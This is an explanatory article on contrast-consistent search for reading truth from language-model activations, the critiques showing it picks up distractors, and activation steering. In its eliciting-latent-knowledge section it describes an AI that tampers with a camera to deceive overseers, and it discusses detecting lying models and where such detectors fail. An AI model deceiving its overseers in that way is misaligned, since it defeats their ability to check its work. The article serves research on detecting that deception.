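# Contrast pairs after contrast-consistent search: from finding truth to reading and steering language models

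## How contrast-consistent search looked for what a model knows

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is a method for finding, without an answer key, which statements a language model treats as true. It uses the numbers the model computes internally, not the answers it writes. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, December 2022) introduced the method and was presented as a poster in 2023 at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. CCS uses contrast pairs, which are pairs of texts written to differ in only one respect, such as the same question answered "Yes" and answered "No".

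CCS did not become a dependable way to find out what models know, but contrast pairs are now routine. Researchers use them to measure concepts inside a model (representation reading) and to change a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations (steering). There are three possible interpretations of this history. The idea behind CCS may have been right and only its first form poor. The later methods may owe little to CCS. Or the pairs may have had a fault from the start, which the newer methods share. To choose between these interpretations, we need to know what CCS did and what its inventors thought it had shown.

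### Activations, directions and probes

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, often a thousand or more. This list is called the token's activation, or hidden state, at that layer.

A list of numbers is a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A direction is a line through this space along which some feature, such as truth or sentiment, varies. To find how far an activation lies along a direction, we multiply each of its numbers by a matching weight and add the results. A model may not represent a given concept as a direction, and the concept can't be read this way unless it does. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) treats the existence of such a direction as a premise of the whole approach.

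A probe is a simple classifier that reads a feature off a model's activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the linear kind, which uses a single direction, to Alain and Bengio in 2016. To build a truth probe, a researcher usually collects statements known to be true or false, records the model's activation on each, and fits the weights that best separate the two groups, leaving the model unchanged. This method requires people to label the statements as true or false.

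Principal component analysis (PCA) needs no labels. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, describe it as making new, uncorrelated variables that successively maximise variance. The first component is the direction along which the data points spread out most, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining spread. PCA doesn't take into account what the points represent, so it will return a truth direction only if truth is what they differ in most.

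### The gap between saying and knowing

CCS addressed a problem with how language models are trained. A model trained to imitate human writing may repeat human misconceptions, and one rewarded for answers that human raters like may produce errors that the raters cannot detect. Burns and colleagues argued that making models larger would probably not fix this, because the problem lies in the training objective rather than in a lack of ability. They also thought that a model may represent truth internally even when its output is false, because truth is a useful feature for many tasks. For instance, a passage that has been accurate so far will probably stay accurate, so a model that represents this accuracy can predict the next words better.

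Here, "know" means roughly that a simple probe could read the right answer from the model's activations, if someone had the labels to train it.

Often nobody has reliable labels. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) had given the standard illustration a year earlier. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault, choosing its actions by predicting what the security camera will show, and people judge the predicted footage. Some plans tamper with the camera so that the footage looks fine after the diamond has gone. To predict that footage correctly, the model must in some sense "know" about the tampering. One could train an extra output, a "reporter", to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using scenes that people understand. But a reporter that translates what the model has worked out would do no better in this training than one that calculates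 what a person watching the footage would believe. Their answers differ only in scenes where people are fooled, and people cannot supply reliable labels for those scenes.

Christiano and colleagues wanted a solution that would hold in the worst case. Burns and colleagues studied the same problem experimentally, on existing models, and proposed using no labels. Burns (2022) explained why this mattered to him in *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge …" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, a post published alongside the paper. He argued that a method that learns from human judgement has a reason to fail on questions people cannot judge. Because a method that never uses human judgement need not fail there, its success on questions people can check is some evidence that it will also work on questions they cannot.

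Researchers still disagree about how much information models hold that their answers don't show. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half the conclusions were valid, but the model answered YES every time. A linear probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen valid item scores higher than a randomly chosen invalid one, so 0.5 is guessing.) Most of this information was also in the model's output, even though the YES answers hid it. The gap between the model's scores for YES and NO ranked the items with an AUC of 0.89. Every item fell on the YES side of the cut-off, and moving the cut-off raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

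Broader surveys disagree too. *Inside-Out* (2025) compared internal and external ways of scoring answers in three models and found more knowledge inside, with an average relative gap of 40%. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models with a direction fitted to 50 labelled questions. On three knowledge benchmarks, the direction did worse than the best reading of the model's output in all 36 combinations of model and benchmark. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, it did better in 11 of the 12 models. The argument from imitation gives reason to expect a gap there, although the advantage vanished in Qwen2.5-14B, one of the larger models.

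### Building the pairs and removing the answer word

CCS begins with a list of yes-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?" For each one, the researcher writes two texts, x⁺ with the question followed by "Yes" and x⁻ with the question followed by "No". Exactly one of them is true, and nobody has to say which. Any two answers that exclude each other work. For film reviews, Burns and colleagues quoted a review, asked whether its sentiment was positive or negative, and ended one text with "positive" and the other with "negative".

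The researcher then runs the model on both texts and records an activation for each, usually at the last token in the last layer. By that point the model has processed the question and the proposed answer together.

The two activations differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one is true and the other false. Only the difference in truth matters here, but the difference in wording may well be larger. To remove the effect of wording, CCS normalises each side separately. It subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" activation, then does the same for the "No" texts with their own average. It also rescales each side, which its inventors considered less essential.

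In a toy example of the effect, each activation has two coordinates. Coordinate 1 is +1 if the answer word is "Yes" and −1 if it is "No". Coordinate 2 is +0.5 if the text is true and −0.5 if it is false. There are four questions, two with the right answer Yes and two with the right answer No.

| Question | Right answer | "Yes" activation | "No" activation | Yes minus No | Yes minus No, after normalisation |
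|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | (1, 0.5) | (−1, −0.5) | (2, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Is grass green? | Yes | (1, 0.5) | (−1, −0.5) | (2, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | No | (1, −0.5) | (−1, 0.5) | (2, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Is ice hotter than steam? | No | (1, −0.5) | (−1, 0.5) | (2, −1) | (0, −1) |

The "Yes" activations average (1, 0) and the "No" activations average (−1, 0). Subtracting each average from its own set of activations removes the mean difference, (2, 0), from every difference vector. The remaining differences vary only along coordinate 2, which represents truth. This sorts the four questions into two groups without using the column of right answers.

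The toy example is easier than the real case because it contains only the answer word and truth, while real activations carry many other features. Normalisation removes the most prominent difference between the two sides of a contrast pair, but *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge.

### The probe and its two losses

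CCS next fits a linear probe to the normalised activations. The probe multiplies an activation h by a list of weights θ, adds a constant b, and passes the result through the sigmoid function σ, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

p(x) = σ(θ·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The output is meant to be the probability that text x is true. An ordinary probe would adjust θ and b until its outputs matched the labels. CCS adjusts them until the outputs behave as probabilities of truth ought to behave. If "Yes" is true with probability 0.9, then "No" should be true with probability 0.1. The consistency loss penalises any departure from that rule:

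consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

By itself this would let the probe off too easily. A probe that gave 0.5 to every text would be perfectly consistent and would answer nothing. The confidence loss therefore penalises a pair unless at least one of its two probabilities is close to zero:

confidence loss = min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

Suppose a probe gives p(x⁺) = 0.9 and p(x⁻) = 0.2. The consistency loss is (0.9 − (1 − 0.2))² = 0.01. The smaller of the two probabilities is 0.2, so the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, and the total for the pair is 0.05.

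| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Confidence alone would not be enough either, because a probe could label every text false and incur no confidence loss, as the row of zeros shows. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) later found that the confidence term, as well as ruling out the 0.5 solution, pulls the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot.

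CCS averages the total loss over all the pairs and reduces it by gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps that should each lower the loss. The result can depend on the random starting weights, so Burns and colleagues ran the procedure ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss, which they could identify without labels.

In the toy example, the weights θ = (0, 10) with b = 0 give every true text a probability of about 0.993 and every false text about 0.007, so the loss is almost zero. Without normalisation, the weights (10, 0) would give every "Yes" text a probability near 1 and every "No" text one near 0. That probe would be consistent and confident, but it would answer Yes to all four questions. Normalisation makes coordinate 1 zero everywhere, so the same weights produce 0.5 for every text and a loss of 0.25.

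To answer a new question, CCS averages its two estimates that the answer is "Yes":

score = (p(x⁺) + 1 − p(x⁻)) / 2

For the pair with 0.9 and 0.2, the score is (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85, which is above 0.5, so the prediction is "Yes".

The last two rows of the loss table both total zero, although they give opposite answers. A probe that assigns high numbers to every false text and low numbers to every true one therefore fits as well as a probe that does the reverse. Burns and colleagues tried both orientations on the test questions and reported whichever gave the higher accuracy. They also sketched a way to identify the correct orientation without labels. If two statements fall into opposite groups, one of them is false, so the statement that joins them with "and" must also be false, and the group it falls into is the false group. A later reviewer, commenting beneath Burns's post, objected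 that choosing the better orientation on test data means that CCS can never score below chance, while the methods it competed with could. The reviewer did not think this invalidated the paper, but did think it weakened the repeated claim to use no labels.

### The first experiments

Burns and colleagues tried the method on six language models (RoBERTa, DeBERTa, GPT-J, T5, UnifiedQA and T0), all small and dated by the standards of 2026. They used ten datasets covering sentiment, news topics, logical entailment, story endings, reading questions and common sense. They turned each task into a choice between two answers, balanced the data so that each answer was right about half the time, and wrote nine prompts per task on average. They took 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 for one small set), fitted CCS on 60% of them and tested it on the rest.

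The researchers mainly compared contrast-consistent search with zero-shot prompting, which means asking the model the question without worked examples and taking the answer it gives the higher probability. Models often lean towards one answer regardless of the question, so the researchers also ran a calibrated version, shifting the cut-off until the model chose each answer half the time. They used logistic regression, an ordinary probe trained with the correct labels, as a ceiling. Accuracies are in per cent.

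| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | T0 | Mean without T0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 60.1 | 68.6 | 53.2 | 55.4 | 76.8 | 87.9 | 62.8 |
| Calibrated zero-shot | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 90.5 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 77.6 | 71.2 |
| Probe trained with labels | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 90.5 | 83.7 |

CCS raised average accuracy from 67.2% with the calibrated baseline to 71.2%. The average covers five of the six models mentioned in the abstract, because T0 had already trained on nine of the ten datasets. The gain was largest for T5 (almost 13 points) and GPT-J (almost 6), the two models whose own answers were closest to guessing. DeBERTa and UnifiedQA gained about two points each, and RoBERTa lost about two. This pattern fits the idea that activations can hold information that doesn't appear in the output.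 CCS still scored more than 12 points below the probe trained with labels. Newer label-free methods have done much better. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports 90.9% on TruthfulQA for its own method and 63.0% for CCS.

The accuracy of CCS also depended less on the wording of the question. Across different prompts for the same task, its standard deviation averaged 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for calibrated zero-shot.

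In the experiment closest to the motivating problem, the researchers tried to make models answer wrongly. They put a series of absurd answers before each question, including that human life expectancy in the United States is 10 years and that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. They hoped that a model would imitate the bad answers in its output while its internal knowledge stayed intact. Only UnifiedQA's calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell sharply, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

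This looks like what the method was meant to do, and the paper presents it as an initial proof of concept, but it also gives reasons for doubt. When the researchers filled the prefix with correct answers, the models behaved in much the same way, so the drop may have come from the unusual added text rather than from the models imitating false answers. CCS also held up only on activations from UnifiedQA's encoder, the part of the model that reads the input. On activations from the decoder, which produces the output, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, about as much as zero-shot accuracy had fallen.

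The researchers also tested whether CCS had found something more general than a quirk of one dataset. A probe fitted only to Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, slightly better than probes fitted to each dataset separately. In another test, they used a version of DeBERTa without its usual extra training and placed the answer word in the middle of the text, so that the model's final output should have carried little information. CCS still reached 93.7% on the Amazon reviews, compared with 71.6% for reading the model's outputs. CCS often needed only a small amount of data, and applying PCA to the normalised differences worked nearly as well.

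### What the inventors claimed

The paper's strongest claims are that CCS "can accurately recover knowledge from model representations" and that an outside source of truth may not be necessary. But Burns and colleagues called the work an initial step. They noted that in practice CCS "just finds a direction in representation space that attains high accuracy", asked in what sense such a direction represents truth, and called their answer preliminary. The method also assumes that the model can judge whether a statement is true and does so while processing the text, and they did not know when those conditions hold. They had not tested CCS on a model that was actively lying because they knew of no suitable test.

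Burns's post went further than the paper in describing the limits of the results. He wrote that they did not show that existing models have beliefs in any very meaningful sense, that CCS could recover knowledge beyond the human level, or that anyone could separate what a model believes from what a person would say. He guessed that the models of 2022 represented only something like "what a human would say is true". A feature for what the model believes and a feature for what a person would say would both pass the consistency test, since a person who accepts a statement also rejects its negation. CCS therefore has the same problem as the two reporters in the vault, even though it uses no human labels.

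Burns thought further label-free tests could tell the two features apart. On a question that no person can answer, a direction that tracks human opinion should give a score near 0.5, while one that tracks the belief of a more capable model should give a confident yes or no. He offered this as a sketch for future systems, and said that research on recovering superhuman knowledge lacked good evaluation methods.

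## Why contrast-consistent search did not find knowledge

In 2023, several researchers tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) under new conditions. Their results bear on three possible reasons for its failure: the loss may reward the wrong probes, the contrast pairs may differ in more than truth even after normalisation, or there may be no way to pick out knowledge without labels. The reason matters for representation reading and steering, which use contrast pairs without the CCS loss and often with labels.

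### Many directions that work about equally well

Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, reran CCS on two of the original models, UnifiedQA and GPT-J. CCS had been most accurate on UnifiedQA, while GPT-J was trained only to predict the next token. Roger kept only datasets on which a probe trained with labels reached at least 90% accuracy, so the right answers could certainly be read from the models' activations.

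Some of the results favoured CCS. A single probe fitted to all the datasets together did about as well as separate probes, so CCS had found something that the datasets share. But untrained probes with random weights averaged 75% on some of the easier datasets, partly because choosing the better orientation lifts every probe to at least 50%. One of the inventors of CCS replied that going from 75% to 95% still removes four-fifths of the errors, but agreed that future work should compare its results with those of random probes.

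Roger then looked for other directions that worked as well as the one CCS had found. He ran CCS repeatedly, requiring each new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones, until he had 20. On UnifiedQA, with one probe for all datasets, the first direction was 92% accurate and the second 91%, and accuracy fell only slightly over the whole series. Burns had hoped that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, so that a little extra information could identify the model's own beliefs. Roger thought that identifying them would take at least 20 yes-no choices, because combinations of the 20 directions often worked too.

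The inventor who replied suspected that the 20 directions were all picking up the same feature. For example, suppose every true text has the activation (1, 1, …, 1) and every false text has (−1, −1, …, −1). Each coordinate sorts the texts perfectly and is at right angles to the rest, yet the texts differ in only one way. Another of Roger's experiments supports this explanation. When he removed a single direction from the activations, the difference between the means of the true and false texts, accuracy fell to about 50% for both CCS and probes trained with labels. The 20 directions are therefore not good evidence of 20 different notions of truth, but they do show that the loss doesn't single out one direction, which is a problem for anyone who wants to delete or alter the model's representation of truth.

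On questions held out of training, the fitted probe's loss was sometimes above 0.2, which is worse than the loss of a probe that ignores the text and always outputs 0.4 (0.4² + (0.4 − 0.6)² = 0.2). The trained probes often rated "Yes" and "No" both true or both false. They were still accurate, because CCS averages the two outputs and the correct one was usually more confident. But such outputs are hard to interpret as a model's degrees of belief. The inventor who replied cared more about accuracy than about loss and described CCS as a way of sorting texts into two clusters.

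The accuracy of CCS on GPT-J also depended on the last few words of the text. When Roger added "That's right!" or "Mark for this question:" after the answer, CCS did much worse on the last layer, while a probe trained with labels did not. Activations from eight layers earlier were less sensitive to these additions. Roger tentatively suggested that the last layer holds mainly what the model needs to predict the next token, which may have little to do with whether the preceding statement is true. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang also studied why CCS does poorly on models like GPT-J in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, and reported some improvement.

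### Unbalanced answers

*Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (Angsten and Hays, 2023) reports that normalisation depends on the answers being evenly balanced, as they were in the original experiments. Angsten and Hays noticed this while trying to replicate those experiments.

In the toy example about cats, grass and ice, truth contributes +1 to the difference vector when the right answer is Yes and −1 when it is No. With two questions of each kind, these average zero, and normalisation leaves them alone. Now let p be the share of questions whose right answer is Yes. The average contribution of truth becomes p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, and normalisation subtracts it along with the effect of the answer word. The variance that remains along the truth coordinate is

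1 − (2p − 1)² = 4p(1 − p)

| Right answers that are Yes | Average subtracted | Yes questions afterwards | No questions afterwards | Remaining variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.6 | +0.4 | −1.6 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 0.8 | +0.2 | −1.8 | 0.36 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | (none) | 0 |

This makes truth vary less, so another feature can more easily outrank it. It also shrinks the margin for Yes questions. At 90:10, a Yes question that started at 0.6 instead of 1 would end at −0.2, on the wrong side of zero, even if the probe had found the truth coordinate exactly. When every right answer is Yes, truth and the answer word vary together perfectly, so subtracting one removes the other.

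Angsten and Hays dropped examples from the original datasets to create different degrees of imbalance. CCS became considerably worse at 20:80 on IMDb, a set of film reviews, and at 10:90 on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. They found CCS surprisingly robust on some datasets, but pointed out that its intended uses may involve very unbalanced data. For example, if the question is whether a proposed plan would be catastrophic, the answer should nearly always be No. A researcher must know the answers to balance such a dataset, so CCS had been relying on labels indirectly.

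More recent experiments only partly match the toy example. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) fitted CCS and PCA probes to Llama 3.1 8B, using proposed solutions to school mathematics problems. When all the solutions in the training set were correct, both methods did much worse than with a balanced set, as the toy example predicts. But when all the solutions were incorrect, they did as well as with the balanced set or better. The formula gives zero variance whether the solutions are all correct or all incorrect, so real activations must carry information about correctness that the toy example leaves out.

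The same researchers also tried to separate malicious computer commands from safe ones, a task where almost all the training data would naturally be safe. When 99% or 100% of the examples were safe, only one method exceeded an AUC of 0.75. That method used labels from a different and much easier task, judging which of two numbers is larger. It reached 0.87 on the larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. Canavan and colleagues suggested using a model's own rough answers to rebalance the data, but noted that those answers might track the wrong feature.

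### A loss that any feature can satisfy

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that the CCS loss does not favour knowledge over any other yes-no feature of the questions, a problem that balanced data would not have solved. The team, mostly at Google DeepMind, had hoped to build a deception detector with CCS.

Their first theorem takes any function h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question q. It could be the right answer, but it could equally be a coin flip. Define a probe by

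p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q)

The consistency loss is [h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = 0. The confidence loss is the square of the smaller of h(q) and 1 − h(q), which is also 0 because one of the two is always 0. The score that CCS uses to answer the question is (h(q) + 1 − (1 − h(q))) / 2 = h(q). So for every such feature, there is a zero-loss probe whose score is exactly that feature.

For example, suppose someone adds "Banana" to the end of both texts for a random half of the questions, and "Shed" for the rest. Let h be 1 for "Banana" and 0 for "Shed".

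| End of the text | Probe output |
|---|---|
| Yes. Banana | 1 |
| No. Banana | 0 |
| Yes. Shed | 0 |
| No. Shed | 1 |

For a banana question, the two outputs are 1 and 0, so the loss is zero and the score is (1 + 1 − 0) / 2 = 1. For a shed question, they are 0 and 1, so the loss is again zero and the score is 0. The probe's outputs for "Yes" and "No" are opposite and fully confident, as CCS requires, but the classifier detects only whether the word was "Banana".

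The second theorem concerns imperfect probes. Starting from any probe, one can choose any set of questions and replace both outputs p with 1 − p on those questions. This reverses the answers there and leaves the loss unchanged. If the outputs for a pair were 0.9 and 0.2, they become 0.1 and 0.8, and the consistency loss is 0.01 both times. (The original confidence loss would change, because it rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. Farquhar and colleagues corrected this imbalance before proving the theorem and used the corrected loss in their experiments.)

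Filan (2024), interviewing Vikrant Varma about the work, gave another example: a probe could answer "Are cats mammals?" according to whether Tony Abbott is the prime minister of Australia, and its loss would be as good as that of a probe that tracks truth. If CCS does find truth, it must be because truth is easy to find in the activations, since the loss gives no reason to expect it.

### Why normalisation leaves the distractor in place

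Normalisation was supposed to remove the effect of the answer word, but the banana probe still depends on that word. The probe outputs 1 when either the text ends in "Banana" or the answer is "No", but not both. This combination is called an exclusive or (XOR).

Normalisation removes only what differs on average between the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts. In each group, half the texts end in "Banana" and half in "Shed", so the XOR is 1 half the time. Its average is therefore the same in both groups, and subtracting the averages doesn't remove it. The plain feature "ends in Banana" is not a problem, because it is the same for both texts in a pair and cancels in the difference vector.

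A more thorough normalisation could easily remove truth as well, since truth is the same kind of combination. A text is true if exactly one of these holds: the right answer to the question is Yes, or the text answers "No". CCS works only because the subtraction does not remove this particular combination.

However, a linear probe cannot compute the XOR of two features. If we place the four combinations of added word and answer word at the corners of a square, the two that should receive a 1 are diagonally opposite, and no straight line separates them from the other two. The probe can read the XOR only if the model already represents it along a separate direction. Sam Marks doubted that models did this for arbitrary features, and tested it in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024). He found that linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B could read such combinations, including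 some with no obvious use.

It is less certain how common this is. One reader who tried to repeat the result on another model got above 90% accuracy on each of two features separately, but no more than 75% on their XOR. This is weak support, because a probe that only detects whether at least one feature is present matches the XOR in three of the four possible cases. People discussing Marks's post suggested several explanations. The model may compute many combinations in case they are useful later, or it may compute each feature slightly differently when the other is present. Varma gave Filan an explanation closer to the second, that the model reads "Banana" together with a claim about the review and does some computation that depends on both.

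### Bananas, Alice and Professor Smith

To find out what CCS picks up in practice, Farquhar and colleagues used three models: T5-11B, from the original study; T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B further trained to follow instructions; and Chinchilla, a GPT-type model with 70 billion parameters. They compared CCS with PCA and with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each point to the group with the nearest average. All three methods used the same contrast pairs and no labels. They ran each method from 50 random starting points and reported every run, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept the run with the lowest loss.

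The first experiment tested the banana case on film reviews, with "Banana" or "Shed" as the added word. On Chinchilla, CCS, PCA and k-means all fell to 50% accuracy at judging the reviews, which is chance. PCA and k-means instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" with high accuracy. The CCS runs split into two groups, and a substantial number of them identified the added word with 100% accuracy. Keeping the run with the lowest loss would not reliably fix this, because a probe that detects the added word can have as low a loss as one that detects truth.

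In the second experiment, the prompt introduced a character called Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. It then gave her opinion of whether the review was positive or negative, which was chosen at random. On Chinchilla, the methods predicted Alice's opinion well and the sentiment of the review badly, and this time the CCS runs mostly agreed with one another. The effect was clear after one statement of her opinion in Chinchilla and T5-11B, but only after about five in T5-FLAN-XXL. Farquhar and colleagues warned that a simple feature, whether the word for Alice's opinion matches the answer word, fits the results as well as the belief of a simulated person does.

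In the third experiment, the model had to infer Alice's opinion. Its task was to choose the topic of a short text. The prompt included worked examples in which Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, and explained that she is an anti-capitalist and avoids the word "company". Half of the test texts were about companies. On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS runs gave Alice's wrong answer for these texts but did well on the other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right answer, and accuracy on T5-FLAN-XXL stayed high, so this more natural distractor had a weaker effect.

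The fourth experiment used TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, with no deliberately planted feature. It compared three wordings that a researcher might reasonably choose. The first only asked whether an answer was true, the second added an instruction to take each question literally and avoid common myths, and the third attributed that instruction to a Professor Smith. On Chinchilla, the plain wording produced less accurate classifiers than the other two, especially with PCA and k-means. The differences were less systematic on the other models. Farquhar and colleagues argued that an instruction to be literal should not affect a method that detects knowledge. Even if the instruction changes what the model computes about the text, as one could argue in reply, someone without labels would have no way to know which wording had worked.

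The exceptions in the banana experiment suggest that the methods find whichever feature is most prominent, whether or not that feature is truth. On a topic-classification dataset, Chinchilla's activations varied more with the right answer than with the added word, and PCA and k-means still found the right answer. T5-FLAN-XXL was also more resistant to the added word than the other models.

### Why other algorithms failed on the same pairs

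PCA and k-means do not use the CCS loss, so a bad loss cannot explain their failure. The toy example can explain it if we add a third coordinate for the XOR of the added word and the answer word. This coordinate is +1.5 for "Yes. Banana" and "No. Shed", and −1.5 for "No. Banana" and "Yes. Shed". Subtracting the "No" side of a pair from the "Yes" side then gives +3 for a banana question and −3 for a shed question.

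| Question | Right answer | Added word | Yes minus No | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | Banana | (2, 1, 3) | (0, 1, 3) |
| Is grass green? | Yes | Shed | (2, 1, −3) | (0, 1, −3) |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | No | Banana | (2, −1, 3) | (0, −1, 3) |
| Is ice hotter than steam? | No | Shed | (2, −1, −3) | (0, −1, −3) |

Normalisation removes the answer word, as before. This leaves truth, with a variance of 1, and the added distractor word, with a variance of 9. PCA returns the direction of greatest variance, which is the distractor. K-means minimises the total squared distance from the group averages. That total is 4 when the questions are grouped by distractor and 36 when they are grouped by right answer, so k-means also groups them by distractor.

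CCS can bring its loss arbitrarily close to zero with either feature, but the same weight lowers the loss further when it is on the distractor. With a weight of 4 on the truth coordinate, the probe outputs 0.88 and 0.12, and the loss is about 0.014. With the same weight on the distractor, the outputs are 0.998 and 0.002, and the loss is about 0.000006. This fits Schouten and Bloem's finding that the confidence term draws CCS towards high-variance directions. In the experiments of Farquhar and colleagues, CCS and PCA agreed more often than two unrelated methods of their accuracy would. PCA had already been nearly as accurate as CCS on ordinary data.

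A probe trained with labels worked well in all of these experiments. The activations still contained the right answer, and someone who knew the labels could find it. The pairs were at fault in that they differed in more than truth, and without labels no algorithm had a way to tell which difference was the intended one. (Steering vectors have a related weakness when the two sides of the pairs differ consistently in something other than the intended behaviour.)

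### Distractors that nobody planted

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged that their additions, such as "Banana" at the end of half the entries, were artificial, but distractors also occur in unmodified datasets. Schouten and Bloem found one in COPA, a set of questions about everyday causes and effects that Burns and colleagues had also used. CCS averaged only 59% accuracy on COPA using Llama-2-7b's activations from the answer word. Schouten and Bloem ranked directions by how strongly the two sides of each pair opposed each other relative to the overall variance. The top direction separated unpleasant outcomes, such as guests going hungry, from pleasant ones, such as guests being gracious. The second direction predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy. The model had represented the answer, but the two choices in a pair often also differed in sentiment, which was more prominent.

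Canavan and colleagues added different kinds of distractors to mathematics solutions and compared their effects. When a character in the prompt agreed with a randomly chosen solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than 5 points with extra punctuation and less than 2 with a change of tense. Canavan and colleagues also tested the methods on political statements labeled for both factual accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked about accuracy, the output of nearly every method matched political leaning more closely than accuracy. The exceptions were methods that combined many PCA directions. The methods that failed included ones that only prompt the model and use no contrast pairs, which suggests that the lack of labels for the task matters more than the pairs do.

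Such failures are hard to notice because label-free methods are most useful where nobody can check the answers. Canavan and colleagues pointed out that in those settings a method could keep tracking the wrong feature until it caused serious harm.

### How far the results reach

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a suitable probe exists for every feature. They do not prove that a linear probe can express the feature from a model's actual activations, or that training would find such a probe. For most arbitrary features, such as a fresh coin flip for each question, there is no reason to expect a matching direction in the activations. Linear probes did find some unintended features in the experiments, but the researchers had chosen those features and made them conspicuous.

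A defender of CCS can therefore accept the theorems and argue that truth is usually prominent enough for CCS to find. Filan put a version of this argument to Varma, reasoning that tracking truth helps a model predict what comes next. Varma agreed that this might hold for simple statements but was less sure about text that suggests a particular kind of speaker. If a statement is false but Republicans would endorse it, the model may represent both facts, and either could be more prominent.

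Burns had expected such rivals to be few enough to check one by one. Farquhar and colleagues disagreed, because the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people are useful for predicting internet text. They tried to demonstrate this directly with a dataset of statements that tied political positions to mistaken beliefs, but the probes were inconsistent and inaccurate, and they found no clear case of CCS reading a group's beliefs.

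Five of the six researchers also reported being over 95% confident that CCS is unlikely to help directly with implementing alignment strategies, and 70% confident that the same is true of the wider class of label-free methods that rely on consistency. They thought a method with more demanding consistency conditions might well exclude bananas and sheds, but would have more trouble excluding the beliefs of simulated people, which are consistent in the same ways as knowledge. However, they thought the contrast pairs might still be useful for interpreting models.

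## How representation reading and steering use contrast pairs

The main methods for representation reading and steering still subtract the activation on one side of a contrast pair from the activation on the other, but they don't use the CCS loss. The person who builds the pairs also usually knows which side shows the intended feature.

### Activation addition

Activation addition (ActAdd) needs only one pair of prompts. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, illustrated it with the words "Love" and "Hate". The procedure has four steps:

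1. Run the model on both prompts, padding the shorter one so that they have the same number of tokens, and record the activations at one chosen layer.
2. Subtract the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. The result is the steering vector.
3. Multiply the vector by a number c, which sets the strength of the effect.
4. Run the model on the user's prompt as far as the chosen layer, add the scaled vector to the activations of the first tokens, and let the remaining layers run as usual.

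For an activation h that receives the vector, this amounts to

h′ = h + c(h_Love − h_Hate)

Adding the vector requires no training and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Turner and colleagues gave GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the prompt "I hate you because", and it continued "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". When they added the vector, it continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

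Subtracting the second prompt's activations cancels what the two prompts have in common. The activation for "Love" reflects many things besides affection, such as being a single short word at the start of a text, and "Hate" shares most of them. In early trials, adding "Love" without subtracting anything worked less well. The second prompt doesn't have to be an opposite. To make GPT-2-XL talk about weddings, Turner and colleagues subtracted the activations for a blank space from those for "weddings". At the best layer, more than 90% of the completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without steering.

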